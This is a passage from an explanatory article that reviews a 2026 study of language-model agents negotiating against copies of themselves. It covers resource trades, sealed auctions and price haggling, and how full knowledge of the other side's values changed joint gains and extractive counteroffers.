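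### When models know exactly what the other side values

A deferential agent should find it easier to please the other side when it knows more about them. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how models use such information. Ten models, including several of the strongest from 2026, traded against copies of themselves with instructions to maximise their own gains.

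In one game, two agents could trade two resources, and each preferred the one that the other had in abundance. Both could see who owned what. In the "coarse" condition, each agent also knew which resource the other preferred, and in the "full" condition it knew exactly how much each unit was worth to the other. The agents could exchange up to eight messages, and each model played 90 markets per condition.

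| Model | Joint gains with coarse information | Joint gains with full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The percentages are shares of the largest possible joint gain. Full information also reduced the joint gains of Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, while the older Grok 4.3 did better with it.

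For GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the fall came with more of what Erdogan and colleagues call extractive counteroffers, which raise the proposer's gain but reduce the other side's gain and the total. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents with coarse information exchanged two units for two and achieved the maximum joint gain. With full information, one agent gave one unit and got two back. That agent earned more, but the pair achieved only 75% of the maximum.

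The high joint gains with coarse information don't rule out deference. Each agent preferred what the other had plenty of, so two generous agents could also have reached an excellent deal by giving those things away. The agents' response to full information is much better evidence against deference, because deference wouldn't lead them to make more extractive counteroffers.

A one-round auction produced larger losses. Three buyers and three sellers each named a price without conversation, and a pair could trade only if the buyer's bid was at least the seller's ask. If a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller's cost is 60, a trade would create a surplus of 40, but a bid of 70 and an ask of 90 would prevent the trade and lose that surplus. With full information, the agents demanded better prices and missed more trades. Erdogan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the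 possible gains with coarse information but 64.1% with full information. Grok 4.7's share dropped from 97.4% to 62.1%.

In the sealed auction, some strong assistants lose good deals by asking for too much, which is the opposite of over-acceptance. But nobody can press for a concession in a sealed auction, so it doesn't test whether the models would give way in conversation.

The third game was ordinary haggling over a price, and its results are more ambiguous. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal as

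4 × buyer's share × seller's share

An even split scores 1, a 75–25 split scores 0.75 and a failed negotiation scores 0. In negotiations of up to six messages, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok 4.7's lower average would correspond to a split of about 96–4 if every negotiation had ended in the same deal.

A copy of Grok that accepted 4% may have been calculating rather than deferential. The last message could only accept or refuse, so the final offer worked like an ultimatum, and a responder who cared only about money would have taken the 4%. Failed negotiations could also have lowered the average. The score therefore can't separate deference, calculation and failure to agree.

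Information had nearly the opposite effect in the car negotiations, where Qwen's sellers tended to get less for their concessions when they knew the buyer's priorities. That experiment used an older model, ten terms instead of two resources, rankings instead of exact values, and a prompt that stressed reaching a deal. Any of these could account for the difference. Running the same models through both games with the same instructions would show whether newer models are less accommodating or two resources are just easier to bargain over than ten terms.
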